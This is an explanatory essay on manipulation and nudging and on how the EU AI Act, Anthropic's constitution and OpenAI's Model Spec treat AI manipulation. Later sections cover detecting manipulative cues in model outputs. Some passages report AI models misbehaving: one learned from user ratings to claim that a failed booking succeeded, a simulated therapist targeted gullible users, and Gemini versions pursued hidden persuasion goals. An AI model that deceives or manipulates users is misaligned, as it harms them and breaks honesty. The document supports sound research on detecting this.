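In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), Noggle applies his account to nudges, mainly those that work by making something stand out. On his account, such a nudge isn't manipulative if it makes a fact's prominence better match its real importance to the decision. As Dunstan quotes him, Noggle thinks that putting salad at eye level fails this test because it makes customers more aware that salad is available, which is no more important than the fact that cheesecake is available. A sign about the salad's nutritional value would presumably pass, at least for customers who had given health too little thought.

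Dunstan accepts the trickery account but rejects this verdict. By Noggle's reasoning, every packet of razor blades designed to catch the eye would be manipulative, which Dunstan thinks is absurd. In his view, drawing attention to an irrelevant fact makes someone's thinking worse only if it distracts them from a relevant one. A customer who absent-mindedly takes the nearest salad wasn't considering anything relevant in the first place. By contrast, a company that puts an important clause in small print hides something the customer needs to know.

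This answer works for the absent-minded customer, but not for everyone. A shopper who meant to compare prices may pick up the brightest packet and forget to compare them. On Dunstan's own test, the packet has then made the shopper's thinking worse, and its designer may well have hoped it would. A shop could check for this by asking customers afterwards what they remembered about prices and alternatives, and comparing their answers with those of customers who saw plainer packets.

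Whether saying "90% survival" improves a patient's deliberation also depends on what he is overlooking. It could help a patient who is so frightened by the word "die" that he ignores the greater danger of leaving his disease untreated, but make deliberation worse for one who is already too optimistic about surgery. On Hanna's view, manipulation makes deliberation worse, so only the second patient can complain of manipulation. Noggle's 1996 account focuses on what the surgeon believes, so a surgeon who sincerely mistakes the optimist for a frightened patient doesn't manipulate him.

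### Whether a nudge can give someone a reason

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, the philosopher Neil Levy challenges the assumption that nudges bypass reasoning. He defends "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, one might present evidence on a news channel that the audience trusts, so that it doesn't just harden their existing opinion. Levy considers the objection that evidence has the same weight whoever presents it, so choosing the source still exploits something non-rational.

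Levy also argues more broadly that most nudges give people reasons. People tend to put forward the options they think are good, and others treat this as a recommendation. A surgeon who says "90% survival" suggests that the operation is worth having, and it is reasonable to give weight to a competent surgeon's opinion. In a study Levy discusses, 54% of lung specialists said they would order a scan for a patient with certain symptoms. When the researchers told other specialists that someone had already ordered the scan, only 29% cancelled it. The researchers saw this as a bias, but Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

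If Levy is right, many defaults and frames don't bypass reason, and the important question is whether the recommendation they imply is honest. He accepts that a badly chosen default can undermine people's autonomy by giving them bad reasons, much as a lie does. If an employer picks a default pension plan because the provider pays it a commission, employees who take the default as advice will form a false belief about why the employer chose it, which is the kind of error the trickery account describes.

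Levy's argument fits defaults and frames better than it fits the placement of food on shelves. Customers who grab the first food they see may not have taken its position as advice. Even with defaults, some people follow a recommendation and others just put off the paperwork. A researcher could separate these explanations by telling some employees that a computer had picked their default at random. Employees who had treated the default as advice should then lose a reason to keep it, while those who were putting off the paperwork would probably still keep it.

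### How easily people can resist

Saghai defends nudges on the ground that they leave people free to choose. For that, he thinks, it isn't enough to leave every option open. People must also be able to avoid doing what the nudger wants, without much effort, if they don't want to do it. He breaks this ability into three conditions:

- the person can become aware of the pressure
- the person can stop themselves from acting on it
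- nothing in the influence or the circumstances seriously weakens either ability

Time pressure, fatigue, stress and distraction can all violate the third condition. When a policy affects many people, Saghai applies the test to the average person affected, although he thinks officials are also responsible for predictable effects on more vulnerable people. He calls an influence a "behavioural prod" if it uses the same mental shortcuts as a nudge but is hard to resist.

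Putting healthy food at eye level passes Saghai's test, and so does giving patients a generic medicine unless they ask for the brand. A television drug advertisement that shows butterflies and happy people while a monotonous voice reads out the side effects fails the test, so it is a prod. Giving people a false memory of loving asparagus as children, which researchers did to make them keener to eat it, is also a prod. Saghai says the Montana message is a nudge because it is accurate, although he leaves it off his final list. A version with inflated figures would fail because students expect a university to tell the truth and are less likely to question what it says.

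De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that a nudge can be easy to resist even if it is not easy to notice. This seems right in the cafeteria, where someone who hates salad will walk past it without ever wondering why it is at eye level.

How easily someone can resist an influence is therefore a poor test of whether it is manipulative, and Saghai doesn't propose it as one. In *Nudging for Liberals*, the philosopher Andrés Moles argues that nudges are sometimes manipulative but easy enough to resist that governments can use them for legitimate aims. Similarly, the target of a clumsy guilt trip may shrug it off even though the speaker was trying to manipulate them.

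Saghai's test also doesn't cover people who have no preference yet, because it depends on whether they could resist an influence if they didn't want to do what it encourages. He concludes that an influence that creates a new preference isn't a nudge, though it may still be permissible. This exclusion matters for AI assistants because people often ask them for help when they don't know what they want.

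### Good intentions and consent

Wilkinson thinks a nudge is manipulative only if the nudger is trying to control people and uses a manipulative method. Some officials who set up an opt-out pension accept that saving is wrong for certain people and are happy for them to leave, so Wilkinson doesn't think they manipulate anyone. Other officials say they will try nudging first and regulate if it fails. They clearly want a particular result, so they do manipulate people if their method is also manipulative. Two governments could therefore send out identical forms, and only one of them would be manipulating its citizens.

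Wilkinson doesn't think manipulation is always wrong overall. Dashed lines on a road can make drivers feel they are going faster than they are, so they slow down and have fewer crashes. If that is manipulation, he says, it is a tiny amount and seems justified. He also thinks there may be nothing wrong with manipulating people who agree to it. He took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have been glad to be enrolled by default.

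Nys and Engelen reach a similar conclusion about health policy in *Judging Nudging* (2017). They argue that nudges needn't be manipulative, and that manipulative ones can be justified, for instance when they preserve people's autonomy. They also think a nudge that violates some people's autonomy can be legitimate if a genuinely democratic procedure produced it. An AI company can't easily use that defence, since users don't vote on its defaults. It could instead rely on consent by asking users, before steering them, whether they want help saving more or eating better.

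### Framing that nobody can avoid

Some defenders of nudges argue that choosing a frame deliberately can't be manipulative, because there is no neutral alternative. The surgeon has to give one of the two figures first, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Thaler and Sunstein add that even arranging the food at random would influence what people eat.

The Stanford entry replies with a story about Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. He sees a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, the fact that people are always subject to accidental influences doesn't entitle anyone to influence them on purpose. Pelle Hansen and Andreas Jespersen argue along related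 lines in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that policymakers become responsible for an influence when they intervene intentionally.

The subway story defeats the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't show that deliberate framing is wrong. Jones pushes his rival harder than the crowd would have and makes him late, whereas salad at eye level may attract people no more strongly than cake would in the same place. A defender of nudges can therefore say that a nudge only replaces one influence with another of the same kind.

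The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that if this defence shows that typical nudges are harmless, it also shows that a certain neurochemical intervention is harmless. Most people would intuitively think that intervention wrong, so defenders would have to either accept it or explain why substitution excuses only the nudge.

Many nudges are avoidable. The Montana universities didn't have to send their message, and an employer can make every new employee tick "yes" or "no" instead of setting a default. The argument that nudges are inevitable applies best to order and position. Even there, it shows only that people can't reasonably complain about being influenced at all. They can still complain about why someone chose one influence over another. A surgeon who tosses a coin to decide which figure to give first influences every patient but doesn't steer them towards surgery.

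### How strong nudges are

The case for nudging depends on its effectiveness, which researchers seem to have overestimated. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, reviews the evidence. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, equivalent to about six and a half IQ points.

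Published studies may overstate how well nudges work, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Mertens and colleagues corrected for a moderate bias of this kind, which reduced the average to 0.31. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data later that year and argued that the bias was severe. After correcting for it, they found no evidence that nudges work. Mertens and colleagues replied, but according to Dung they didn't dispute their critics' main objections.

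DellaVigna and Linos avoided the problem by obtaining all 126 trials that two of the largest nudge units in the United States had run. They compared these with trials published in academic journals.

| | Academic trials | Nudge unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Average number of participants | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

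The last row helps explain the first. Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 1.4 points, and many teams test it in trials that have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points. By luck, about 9% of the trials will find a statistically significant benefit, and their average estimate will be about 5.5 points. If journals publish only these trials, readers will think the nudge is about four times as strong as it is.

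Dung concludes that nudges are, on average, much weaker than ethicists had assumed. Still, the government trials found a small but statistically significant effect, and there is little reason to expect a default and a rearranged shelf to be equally powerful. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2022), Parmer notes that the order of candidates on a ballot also has a small but measurable effect on elections.

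### What weak effects imply

Under a process criterion, a small average effect doesn't make a nudge acceptable, just as a lie is still a lie if only one person in a hundred believes it. But some definitions, such as Barnhill's, count an influence as manipulation only if it succeeds, so on their terms a weak nudge manipulates few people, even if its designer tried to manipulate thousands.

A nudge's small average effect doesn't show that people could easily resist it. If a letter raises enrolment by 1.4 percentage points, 14 more people in every 1,000 enrol, and the letter makes no difference to whether the rest do. The average doesn't show whether those 14 could have resisted, and they may have been the most tired or anxious people in the group. Conversely, nearly everyone may keep a default they could easily reject, because keeping it is sensible.

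Weak effects matter more for whether a manipulative nudge is justified. Dung argues that a weaker nudge is usually harder to justify, even though it controls people less, because its benefits shrink faster than the objections to it. Suppose officials hide the purpose of a letter and expect it to persuade 87 people in 1,000 to save for retirement, but it persuades only 14. The benefit is less than a sixth of what they expected, while the secrecy is the same. He concedes that some objections weaken along with the effect, such as the complaint that a nudge stops people from acting on their own desires.

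Small effects also require large samples to detect. Suppose half of a company's customers would choose an option without a nudge. A tester would need about 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 1.4 percentage points, but only about 520 in each group for a rise of 8.7 points. A rule that prohibits only nudges with a proven effect would therefore be hard to enforce for smaller companies, whereas a tester can look at one screen to check whether a default is disclosed.

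### An assistant that has to order, preselect and describe

Suppose an employee asks a workplace assistant to help her choose one of three pension funds, A, B and C, and says only that she wants low fees. The assistant has to list the funds in some order and describe each one's risks. The form it fills in has one fund already selected. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission if she chooses fund C.

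The order of the list is like the arrangement of food on a shelf. If the assistant puts the cheapest fund first and says it has sorted the funds by fee, the order draws attention to something the employee cares about, and she can see why that fund is first. If the assistant sorts the funds by commission without telling her, the order may be manipulative on several accounts. The influence is hidden, the company chose it without regard to her reasons, and she may mistake the top position for advice. Neither order is manipulative on the pressure account, because she can choose any fund equally easily.

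A tester can find out whether commission affects the order by moving the commission from fund C to fund A, then to fund B, while keeping everything else the same. If each fund tends to rise in the list when it earns the commission, the assistant is favouring the company. As with the broadband chatbot, the tester should repeat this many times.

The preselected fund is a default. The assistant could leave the choice blank, but some employees might then never finish the form and save nothing. Selecting the cheapest fund is easier to defend, because it follows the employee's stated wish and the assistant can explain this next to the selection. The tester can also check Saghai's third condition, since a default that is easy to change without time pressure may be much harder to resist if the assistant says the form will expire in two minutes.

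His test is less helpful if the employee has no preference about funds, because she then has no wish that would give her a reason to resist the default. The assistant could first ask when she plans to retire and how she would feel about losing money for a few years, but the wording and order of those questions would also influence her. A designer can reduce this influence by varying the order and checking whether the recommendation changes.

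The description of risk works like the surgeon's statistics. An assistant could say that a fund gained value in 16 of the past 20 years or that it lost value in four. It can give both figures, but it has to put one first. Having to choose an order does not justify describing fund C by its good years and the other two funds by their bad years. Each sentence would be true, but the comparison would make fund C look safer than it is. A tester can detect this from the text alone by checking whether the assistant describes all three funds the same way.

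These checks would miss a bias caused by a factor that nobody thought to vary. For example, the assistant might favour the best-known provider because its training text praised that provider more often. The commission test wouldn't reveal this, and the descriptions might still be consistent. Even a weak bias could affect many people. If it shifted choices by 1.4 percentage points, the average in the government trials, 14,000 people in every million would choose a different pension fund.

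## The accounts written into law and AI developers' rules

The EU's main rule on AI manipulation, Article 5 of the AI Act, bans manipulative AI systems only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A weak bias like the pension assistant's could affect thousands of people without breaking this rule, because a slightly worse pension fund may not be harmful enough. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for their own models cover much milder influence, down to a single misleading sentence. The Act and the two companies' rules each combine parts of several philosophical accounts, mostly without defining manipulation.

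### The four conditions in Article 5(1)(a)

The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator explains that the conditions are cumulative, so a system that meets all but one of them is outside the ban. Apart from the requirement that someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system, there are four:

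- the system uses a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- they therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made
- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to

The first condition concerns process, and the others mostly concern outcomes. A tester can look for the technique before release, but must estimate what users would have decided without the technique and how badly their decision will turn out.

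The European Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques through amendments. Without those amendments, the ban would have followed the strictest reading of the bypassing account and rarely applied to chatbots.

The Act doesn't define a manipulative technique. Its preamble describes techniques that people aren't conscious of, and techniques that they are aware of but are still deceived by or can't control or resist. The first description is the hidden-influence account. The second resembles Saghai's test of whether people can easily resist a nudge, and it might cover some kinds of open pressure. But it fits the exhausting subscription poorly, because a customer who gives up after two phone calls could usually have made the other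 two.

Deceptive techniques belong to the trickery account, although the law mainly covers false beliefs and has no separate standard for unwarranted guilt or misplaced desire. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) give the example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to defraud someone, which is almost identical to the scammer test case.

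The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban applies even when nobody intends the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must. According to the guidelines, a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that happens to reward them. Covering unintended manipulation puts the ban closer to Klenk's functional reading than to Noggle's account. The small model that learned from users' ratings to say a failed booking had succeeded would be using a deceptive technique, even though nobody had asked it to lie.

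### Where the Commission draws the line at persuasion

The Commission's guidelines, which *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) describes as non-binding, try to separate manipulation from lawful persuasion. They describe manipulation as mostly covert and often exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. A system that persuades lawfully is open about its aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them able to judge it for themselves. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason, so the guidelines avoid the problem that the smoking warning raises for the looser bypassing account. Advertising is also not manipulative just because an AI system has personalised it, which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists among the main lessons for companies.

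These two descriptions leave a gap. A fitness app's message that reads "I'll message you every hour until you renew" is open about its purpose and contains nothing false. The tactic isn't covert, so it doesn't fit the Commission's description of manipulation, but it doesn't help users evaluate a membership either. It is clearly manipulation under the pressure account. A regulator applying the guidelines would have to argue that users can't resist the messages, but many could, by deleting the app.

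### How much harm is significant

The requirement of significant harm excludes the job candidate's suit and the chatbot's friendly tone without any theory of why they are acceptable. It also excludes much that people would call manipulation. For example, a companion app that makes someone feel guilty for logging off may delay them by less than a minute.

Suppose a shopping assistant falsely tells 100,000 customers that an offer ends tonight, and 2,000 of them buy a €20 gadget they would not otherwise have bought. Together they spend €40,000, but a regulator would struggle to call €20 a significant harm to any one customer. If the assistant instead sells a worthless €5,000 investment course, and the same lie sways only eight people, the total is again €40,000, but each of the eight has a much stronger complaint. Both systems use the same lie, so a designer who checked only the wording would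 have to treat them alike.

The guidelines soften this contrast by listing the number of people affected and the build-up of small harms as relevant factors. A regulator also doesn't have to wait until someone is harmed, because likely harm is enough. A draft from April 2023, reproduced in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), covered harm that was "likely", whereas the final law requires it to be "reasonably likely". The added word favours a company that could not have foreseen the harm.

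A false deadline that is not covered by Article 5 of the AI Act can still be illegal, because EU consumer law already prohibits misleading sales practices. The Act's ban adds to those rules and is aimed at the worst cases.

### Exploiting a vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, materially distort their behaviour, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges, which it may do quite openly.

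This part of the Act comes closest to the pressure account, particularly to Rudinow's idea that manipulators play on a weakness. Its closed list avoids the vagueness of Rudinow's definition but leaves out many people whom a chatbot could easily exploit. The list probably covers someone in debt, because it refers to a person's economic situation. It may not cover a lonely widower with a good pension, unless his age makes him vulnerable, and it almost certainly doesn't cover a healthy 35-year-old who is unusually prone to guilt.

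A designer can check some of this by changing the system's inputs. If changing a user's stated age from 35 to 15 makes a shopping assistant push harder for a sale, the system is responding to the vulnerability, and the tester doesn't need to know what it "intended". The simulated therapist that singled out gullible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment would fail such a test.

### Rules about a model's capabilities

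Two other texts use the phrase "harmful manipulation" for influence on a much larger scale than a single bad message. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it must assess several risks to society, including harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. The code focuses on attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, and lists persuasion alongside deception and personalised targeting as means. It emphasises influence that people can't reasonably detect, but detectable influence can also count.

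Google DeepMind uses its Frontier Safety Framework to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to change their beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

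Both criteria mainly concern outcomes. That suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, who needs to know how much damage it could do and doesn't need to classify each sentence. But the criteria give little guidance on what the model should say to a particular customer. A model could guilt-trip every user who says goodbye and still stay far below Google DeepMind's threshold. And since the code counts persuasion as a possible means, a regulator might be concerned about a model that changed millions of votes with accurate arguments, even though none of those arguments would be manipulative under the trickery account.

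### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic trains its model Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character it wants the model to have. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, though they accept that clear rules make violations easier to identify and that relying on judgement sacrifices some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". The document therefore mostly doesn't try to provide the kind of checkable rule a designer might look for.

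The constitution still gives fairly specific guidance on manipulation. Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise "bypass someone's rational agency", which is the bypassing account almost word for word. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. That condition is similar to Noggle's ideals and, unlike the bypassing account, it provides a way to tell the warning about chest pain from needless frightening. The constitution also rules out creating false impressions with technically true statements or selective framing, so an assistant that describes two successful trials and hides eight failures would violate it.

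Another rule covers pressure. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for instance with false urgency or threats. The phrase "against their interests" works like Barnhill's extra condition. A business could argue that a little false urgency about a dental check-up benefits the patient, although the ban on deception would still apply.

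Askell and colleagues add a disclosure test. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong. The test is a warning sign rather than a definition of manipulation. It belongs with the hidden-influence account but is less demanding, because Claude only has to be willing to explain its influence, not explain it every time.

The test works well for the mattress chatbot, which would have to admit, "I mentioned your neighbours because the shop earns more on this model." It works badly for open pressure, because teenagers who nag are comfortable disclosing what they are doing. The result also depends on what the model has learned to be comfortable with. If a companion model has learned in training that guilt trips are a form of affection, it could disclose them without hesitation, much as a sincere believer in a useless remedy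 passes Noggle's test.

A tester could make the idea more objective by attaching a written disclosure to the reply and observing whether users still accept the advice when they can read why they got it. Asking the model whether it feels comfortable would produce weaker evidence, since the model trained on users' ratings often wrote justifications for the behaviour that training had rewarded.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

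OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec*, relies more on rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the document's principles of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. Among its fixed commitments in the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI undertakes not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the revision of 29 October 2026 left these commitments unchanged. They concern what people do with the models, such as running a propaganda campaign, more than how a model treats the person it is talking to.

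For ordinary conversations, the 2025 version told the model not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counted concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, so this was largely a rule against trickery. OpenAI's 2026 revision aims more broadly for models that support human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

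One passage quoted by Mowshowitz is about a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can raise what the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The objection is that the model would be deciding for the user, whether by trickery, by pressure or by simply not sending the email. None of the four accounts describes the problem quite this way, though the permitted method is close to Klenk's idea of revealing reasons.

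The rule closest to a duty of disclosure concerns personal information. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model should give full and accurate answers when users ask how it used their earlier conversations or stored memories. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Unlike Anthropic's test, this rule calls for disclosure, though only when a user asks. It is also easier to check. A tester can ask for a loan recommendation with and without a stored memory that the user has financial worries. If the recommendation changes and the model denies having used the memory, it has broken the rule.

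The rest is harder to enforce. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. Testers who score a model on them would probably agree with one another, but would learn little about where the boundary lies. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

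### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Lawmakers could also create a general right not to be manipulated and let courts work out its limits. Sunstein argues for such a right in his 2025 book *Manipulation*. He thinks an approximate definition is enough, because the law can begin with the worst practices and extend the right later. He targets practices that take people's money or time without their real consent, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are needlessly hard to cancel. A general ban on manipulation would be too vague and cover too much, and most lies aren't illegal either.

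This order of work helps with the subscription. Sunstein's older test of sufficient reflection is hard to apply to customers who understand the obstacles and give up anyway. A rule that cancelling must take no more steps than signing up covers them without settling whether their deliberation suffered, and an inspector can count the steps. But a company can replace a forbidden tactic with one that isn't on the list. A court would then need the approximate definition to decide whether the new tactic is similar enough to the old ones.

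### The health assistant under each text

Whether the health assistant may use a user's purchases to shame them for a meal depends on who they are and what they have asked for. The table covers a healthy adult who did not ask for this, an adult who asked for a harsh diet coach, and a 15-year-old whose messages reveal an eating disorder. The verdicts are interpretations of general texts, and no court or company has ruled on the case.

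| Text | Adult who didn't ask | Adult who asked for harshness | Teenager with an eating disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No breach | No breach | Possible breach |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No breach | No breach | Probable breach if the system exploits the disorder |
| Code of practice and Frontier Safety Framework | No verdict on single messages | No verdict on single messages | No verdict on single messages |
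| Anthropic's constitution | Probable breach | Probably acceptable | Breach |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Probable breach | Probably acceptable | Probable breach |
| Sunstein's right | Probably outside the first targets | Outside, given consent | Unclear |

The AI Act and the developers' documents lead to different conclusions about the first adult. The remark meets none of the Act's conditions, because it is open, one rude sentence is unlikely to impair anyone's ability to decide, and the likely result is only that the person eats a salad. It is a problem under Anthropic's constitution because the shame isn't clearly accurate or relevant for someone who never chose a diet. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", which surely includes what to have for lunch. The disclosure test wouldn't catch the remark, because the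 assistant could comfortably say that it was trying to make the user eat better.

Using the purchases may also conflict with OpenAI's text. Cornelißen quotes its principle that the model shouldn't use or mention context "merely because it is available". An assistant that brings up last night's pizza when someone asks for a lunch recipe would probably violate this principle, even if it didn't comment on the pizza.

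A user's request for harsh coaching changes the verdict under both developers' rules, because both companies let users adjust many defaults. It makes no difference under Article 5, which the coaching didn't breach even without the request.

The teenager is the only user for whom the Act is likely to matter. The guidelines include a closely similar example, a well-being chatbot that pushes users into dangerous habits such as exercising without rest or water. If the assistant's remarks lead the teenager to stop eating, the harm is serious and a careful company would have foreseen it. Article 5(1)(b) fits better than 5(1)(a) because a regulator wouldn't have to prove that open shaming is a manipulative technique, but would still have to show that the assistant exploited the disorder and didn't just fail to notice it. It would help to compare the assistant's replies to the teenager with its replies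 to an otherwise identical user without the disorder. However, an assistant that shames everyone equally would pass that comparison and could still hurt the teenager most.

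## Detecting trickery and pressure in what a model says

Anthropic's constitution rules out false urgency and selective framing, but someone still has to find them among millions of conversations. The most direct method is to turn an account of manipulation into a list of manipulative cues, such as an appeal to guilt or a false deadline, and have people or another model look for them. The designer then enforces the list, which may not match the account well.

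### From an account to a list

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, started from the philosophical accounts. They took from Susser and colleagues the idea that manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and from Blumenthal-Barby the distinction between bypassing and countering reason. On their definition, a system's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

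- it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do
- it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information
- it is likely to damage the quality or independence of people's decision-making

Unlike Susser and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't require the influence to be hidden or intentional, so a tester can apply it without knowing what the user noticed or what the system was aiming at.

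A tester still can't tell from the definition which sentences to look for. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore listed six mechanisms of AI persuasion and the model features that contribute to each. The mechanisms are building trust, seeming human, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies such as threats and gaslighting, and changes to how a choice appears, such as cherry-picking facts. To compile the list, they reviewed research in several fields, held workshops with academics, and kept the mechanisms with clear links to persuasion in the literature.

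That method finds features that make a system persuasive, whether or not they make it manipulative. Politeness is on the list because people warm to polite systems. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the mechanisms differ in how harmful they are, and they see little inherent harm in personalisation, since fitting an argument to its audience is part of arguing well. A designer who treated every feature on the list as a sign of manipulation would wrongly flag harmless influence, as in the earlier example of the job candidate's suit.

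### What the eight cues cover

For Google DeepMind's study, Akbulut and colleagues consulted outside experts and chose eight cues from this earlier work. The table sorts them into trickery and pressure, and its last column shows whether each cue's definition excludes honest uses of the same technique.

| Cue | Account | Does the definition exclude honest uses? |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Trickery | Yes, the reward must be highly unlikely |
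| Appeals to fear | Trickery | Yes, the speaker must exaggerate or invent a danger |
| Othering and maligning | Trickery | Partly, since scapegoating means blaming without sufficient justification |
| Doubt about other people and institutions | Trickery, if they are reliable | No |
| Doubt about the user's own perception | Trickery, if the user is right | No |
| Appeals to guilt | Trickery if the guilt is unwarranted, otherwise pressure | No |
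| False urgency or scarcity | Both | Only through the word "false" |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressure | No |

If a definition doesn't exclude honest uses, a judge that follows it literally will produce false positives. A chatbot that warns a patient about a website selling fake cancer cures creates doubt about a source of information, but the doubt is justified. A chatbot that tells a driver to leave a note on the car they have just scraped suggests that driving off would be wrong, and any guilt the driver feels is also justified.

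The list also omits much of both accounts. It has no cue for ordinary false statements, leaving out relevant facts, flattery, or tempting someone to act against their own judgement. An assistant that described two successful trials and hid eight failures would pass. On the pressure side, the list has no cue for nagging, threatening to withdraw friendship, or making it tedious to leave. El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list includes threats, flattery and cherry-picking. Yue and colleagues also fill several of the gaps, with strategies such as fabrication, obfuscation and emotional blackmail. Nagging is harder to add, because a judge that counts cues one response at a time can't detect that a polite request is the thirtieth.

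### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health separately in each of the UK, the US and India. They split participants about equally among one-sided information cards and two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, both with a hidden goal. They instructed one version to use manipulative cues and the other not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after seeing the cards or using the model.

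In the policy conversations, the two versions used cues in 30.3% and 8.8% of their responses. The next table shows how many participants changed sides, counting only those who at first leaned away from the option that the model or the cards promoted.

| Domain | Model told to use cues | Model given only the goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
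| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The two versions of the model did not differ significantly in how many minds they changed on policy or finance. In health, the version told to use cues changed significantly more minds than the other version or the cards. It was also better at strengthening views that participants in the finance experiments already held. So telling a model to manipulate sometimes made it more effective, but the cues may not have been the reason. Akbulut and colleagues measured cue rates only in the policy conversations, where they had validated their judge, and the less effective version had also been told not to deceive.

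### Whether cues predict changes of mind

In the policy conversations, participants' beliefs changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, but participants were more likely to move towards the model's position when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons, and the correlations don't show causation. A model might appeal to guilt only after a participant has resisted its arguments, in which case these appeals would be common in failed conversations even if they helped a little to persuade people.

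Yue and colleagues found a much clearer pattern with simulated users. When they averaged the scores of 13 models in five kinds of scenario, the correlation between a model's total manipulation score and the user's resistance was −0.89. Of the individual strategies, emotional blackmail had the strongest correlation with resistance, at −0.81. However, GPT-4o played the users and a version of it was also the judge, so the pattern may partly reflect what GPT-4o learned in training about how people respond to manipulation. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the two cue rates also changed, roughly doubling to 64.5% and 22.3%.

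Cue rates may also depend heavily on the task. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in six settings, including negotiations and tasks in which the model worked as an agent. For each setting, they ranked the models by how often each one manipulated. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. A company therefore can't assume that a model with a low rate in one product will have a low rate in another.

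These results suggest that a designer can't reliably predict harm by counting cues. El-Sayed and colleagues recommended targeting the process of manipulation partly because it makes harmful outcomes more likely. Akbulut and colleagues did not find the strong link between cues and harm that they had hoped would let developers estimate a model's impact before release.

The results don't show that a process criterion misidentifies manipulation. The experiments measured every change of mind, including those caused by good arguments, and a guilt trip is manipulative even if it fails. Testing whether a rule picks out the right messages requires comparing its classifications with people's labels for those messages, rather than with how many minds the messages changed.

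### How reliably a model judge finds the cues

Akbulut and colleagues compared the verdicts of their own judge, a language model they had given examples of each cue, with university experts' labels on clear cases. The verdicts were right 94.8% of the time. The judge found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its flags were correct.

They then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, leaving out obvious negatives. Two people labelled each response using written definitions and examples. The judge matched their labels only 57.3% of the time.

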